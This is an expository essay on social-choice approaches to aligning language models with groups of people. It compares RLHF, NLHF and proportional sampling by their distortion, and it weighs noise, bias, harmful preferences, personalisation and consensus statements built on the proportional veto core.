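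RLHF can do far worse when the compared responses differ from the ones the model normally writes. Suppose η = 10 and one voter in a thousand values y at 1 and the other responses at 0. The rest value z at 1, x at 0.1 and y at 0. If z appears in comparisons 2,000 times as often as x or y, the rewards of x and y depend mostly on how often each beats z. The minority raises y's win rate against z to 0.10 percent, compared with 0.06 percent for x, so y gets the higher reward. If the KL limit keeps the model from producing z, RLHF then selects y, with an average utility of 0.001, although x would give 0.1. NLHF compares x with y directly and selects x.

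*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, defends RLHF. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the response distributions of the comparison data and the reference policy, rather than to RLHF itself. The paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B limits the log-ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) also predicts that Borda, the rule behind RLHF, will do better when the mismatch is not strong.

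Neither side of this exchange defends proportional answers, and in the model they share, the matching lottery can have much higher distortion than either NLHF or RLHF. Suppose all voters value one response at 1 and 999 others at 0, again with η = 5. The good response wins 99.3 percent of its comparisons, which gives it odds of 148 to 1 against each bad one. With 999 bad responses, however, the matching lottery produces the good one only 13 percent of the time. The distortion is 7.7, and it grows without limit as more bad responses are added. NLHF and RLHF would both always produce the good response.

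### Errors, harm and noise

In that example everyone had the same preferences, and the disagreement came only from unreliable choices. The same problem can arise with two responses. If all labellers prefer y but pick the wrong button 10 percent of the time, matching gives one user in ten the response that nobody wants. A majority vote would remove the error. A defender of matching can reply that developers should separate noise from disagreement before aggregating, for example by asking the same people the same question twice. Answers that change suggest noise, while stable differences between people suggest that they disagree.

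Questions of fact raise a similar objection. If 30 percent of a population believe a popular error, a model that reproduced their answers would repeat the error to three users in ten. Voting can help with facts when its purpose is to find out what is true, and Conitzer and colleagues point to research on this, known as epistemic democracy. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a person drawn at random.

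Xiao and colleagues avoid this objection by matching a group's preferences only on matters of opinion, but many questions mix fact and opinion. For example, whether to ban cars depends partly on whether a ban would reduce pollution, which is a factual question, and partly on how much cleaner air matters compared with convenience, which is a matter of opinion. A developer could exclude inaccurate responses first and then apply the group's proportions to the rest.

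Harmful preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose 2 percent of voters rank a response that insults an ethnic minority first. Under first-choice shares, 20,000 out of a million users would receive it. The people it insults can't prevent this by ranking it last, because the rule ignores everything below first place.

People usually reply that developers should remove such responses before the vote. This is consistent with the axioms, which apply to whatever responses remain. But the decision about what to remove is not proportional, and it may affect the outcome more than the lottery does. Conitzer and colleagues note that the same issue arises with constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. Someone still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine their contributions.

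### One answer per user

Proportions appear only across many answers, while a person who asks once gets one answer. If the model draws from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), a randomly chosen member of the group of five gets their own favourite with probability

0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36.

A model that always argued for the ban would do slightly better, at 0.4. A proportional lottery never gives more people their favourite than a model that always produces the most popular first choice.

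The lottery's advantage is that everyone's favourite has some chance of being chosen. It also keeps both sides of the argument in circulation across a society. But this doesn't help someone who receives a one-sided answer and doesn't know that other users are getting the opposite one. Conitzer and colleagues mention the concern that diverse feedback could make a system behave inconsistently, and a lottery makes it inconsistent by design. Someone who asks twice about the car ban would have a 32 percent chance of getting one argument for it and one against it.

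### Who belongs to the group?

Conitzer and colleagues start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects. Some of them, such as small children and animals, would need representatives. Developers can't ask all the others, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting participants with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone else.

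Every voting method depends on who votes, but proportional methods are especially sensitive. Suppose five commuters from outside the city, who all want the model to argue against the ban, join the five voters. The first-choice shares change from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). Even one additional voter would change the lottery, whereas a majority decision changes only when the vote crosses 50 percent. The matching axioms don't determine whether the commuters should count.

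### Doubts about observed preferences

Some critics reject observed preferences as a target. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, distinguish empirical alignment, which learns from observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which starts from explicit axioms. They think people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them, so they recommend training on principles and using observations mainly to correct a model after deployment.

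Part of their case concerns bias in surveys. A sample may differ from the population of interest, some people refuse to take part, and those who answer may favour whichever option they see first or last. A larger dataset reduces ordinary sampling error but not these biases.

This argument applies directly to matching, because the proportions are the target. If opponents of the ban are half as likely to answer as everyone else, the five voters' first-choice shares appear to be (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Asking more people with the same mix of views doesn't correct this. The same bias affects majority methods, since it reduces y2's lead over y1 to a tie. But some response biases affect majority methods less than matching. If a fifth of labellers always choose the response on the left, and the order is random, a 90/10 split becomes 82/18. The majority response stays the same, but a lottery that matches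 the observed shares chooses the less popular response 18% of the time instead of 10%.

Rodemann and colleagues also argue more broadly that learning from human behaviour confines AI systems to what people can perceive or find useful, which could hinder scientific discovery. This objection applies to all empirical alignment and has little to do with how a model divides its answers about a car ban. Matching falls between their two categories because it takes proportionality as an explicit axiom but gets the proportions from observation.

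*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, is another prominent critique. Halpern and colleagues cite it, among other works, when they criticise standard methods for assuming a shared truth behind people's answers. This criticism applies more to a single reward model than to matching, which doesn't assume that people agree. But matching still treats each choice as something to reproduce, whatever the reasons behind it, so a labeller who prefers an answer because it flatters them counts as much as one who has checked its reasoning.

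### Alternatives to sampling in proportion

Developers have other ways to handle contested questions, and each preserves something different.

| Approach | What a user receives | What remains of the group's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | One response, drawn at random | All the proportions, but only across many users |
| Several views | The main responses together | The range of views, and the proportions only if the answer reports them |
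| Steering | The view they ask for | The proportions among the users who ask |
| Personalising | The response that should suit them | The proportions among users, if the predictions are right |
| Consensus statement | The same statement as everyone else | No proportions, though minorities may be able to block a statement |

*Showing several views.* Conitzer and colleagues suggest using multi-winner voting rules, which select a small set of responses that together reflect what voters want. The model could then present these responses as bullet points. For the five voters, a list with two arguments for the ban, one balanced statement and two arguments against it would reproduce the first-choice shares in one answer. A shorter list with one entry per view would preserve the range of opinion but make a view held by 1 percent look as common as one held by 60 percent. The model could correct that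 impression by stating the percentages, if it knows them.

Halpern and colleagues describe steering, in which a system selects the policy closest to a user's stated preference. If each of the five voters asked for their favourite response, the model would produce the three responses in the proportions 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, just as the lottery does. But everyone would get their favourite, whereas the lottery gives 36 percent of people theirs on average. Steering therefore dominates the lottery for people who know what they want and say so. It can't help someone who hasn't formed a view and so asks an open question.

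A system can instead personalise its responses by inferring a user's preferences from what it knows about them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user, one of which values only response A and the other only response B. Average utility is 1/2 if the system chooses between A and B with the same probabilities for every user, whatever those probabilities are, and 1 if it gives each user the response they value.

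Their algorithm learns a policy for many overlapping groups at once, from one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D within every group, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Small groups need a larger dataset, because the error depends on how many of the sampled users belong to the group. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

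The method doesn't aim to preserve proportions inside a group, so a minority within the group can still go unrepresented if the available information doesn't identify its members. Politics is also a harder subject for the method than coffee. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalised answers could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits. Proportional sampling at least exposes people to views they don't share.

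*Seeking a consensus statement.* Tessler and colleagues' Habermas machine (2024) uses a language model to turn a group's opinions into candidate statements, which the members then vote on. In the team's experiments, participants' views moved closer together. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, objects that the system uses the Schulze voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

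One proposed alternative is the proportional veto core, which is the set of statements that no coalition of voters can block. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set's share of all possible statements exceeds 1 minus the coalition's share of the voters. For example, a coalition of 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it.

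If the three responses count equally, the two opponents of the ban can block y1. They make up 40 percent of the five voters and prefer two thirds of the responses to y1, which is more than the 60 percent they need. The two supporters can block y3 in the same way. Nobody can block y2, because each pair prefers only a third of the responses to it. The core therefore contains only y2, the balanced response, which the fewest voters rank first. Minorities keep the power to block responses in proportion to their size, but they don't get a proportional share of the answers.

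Unlike first-choice shares, this also gives the targets of an insult some protection. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If the minority makes up more than 1 percent of the voters and prefers all the neutral summaries to the insult, it can block the insult. Under the Schulze rule, the insult could win if a slight majority favoured it.

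The protection depends on how often the language model writes each statement, because these frequencies determine how much of the set a coalition must agree on. Chooi and colleagues therefore want a distribution that voters broadly accept, such as one from a base model or one built from the perspectives of randomly drawn voters. In their experiments with simulated preferences, consensus statements written by a language model generally came close to the core, but they did significantly worse when the model was poorly tuned to the population.
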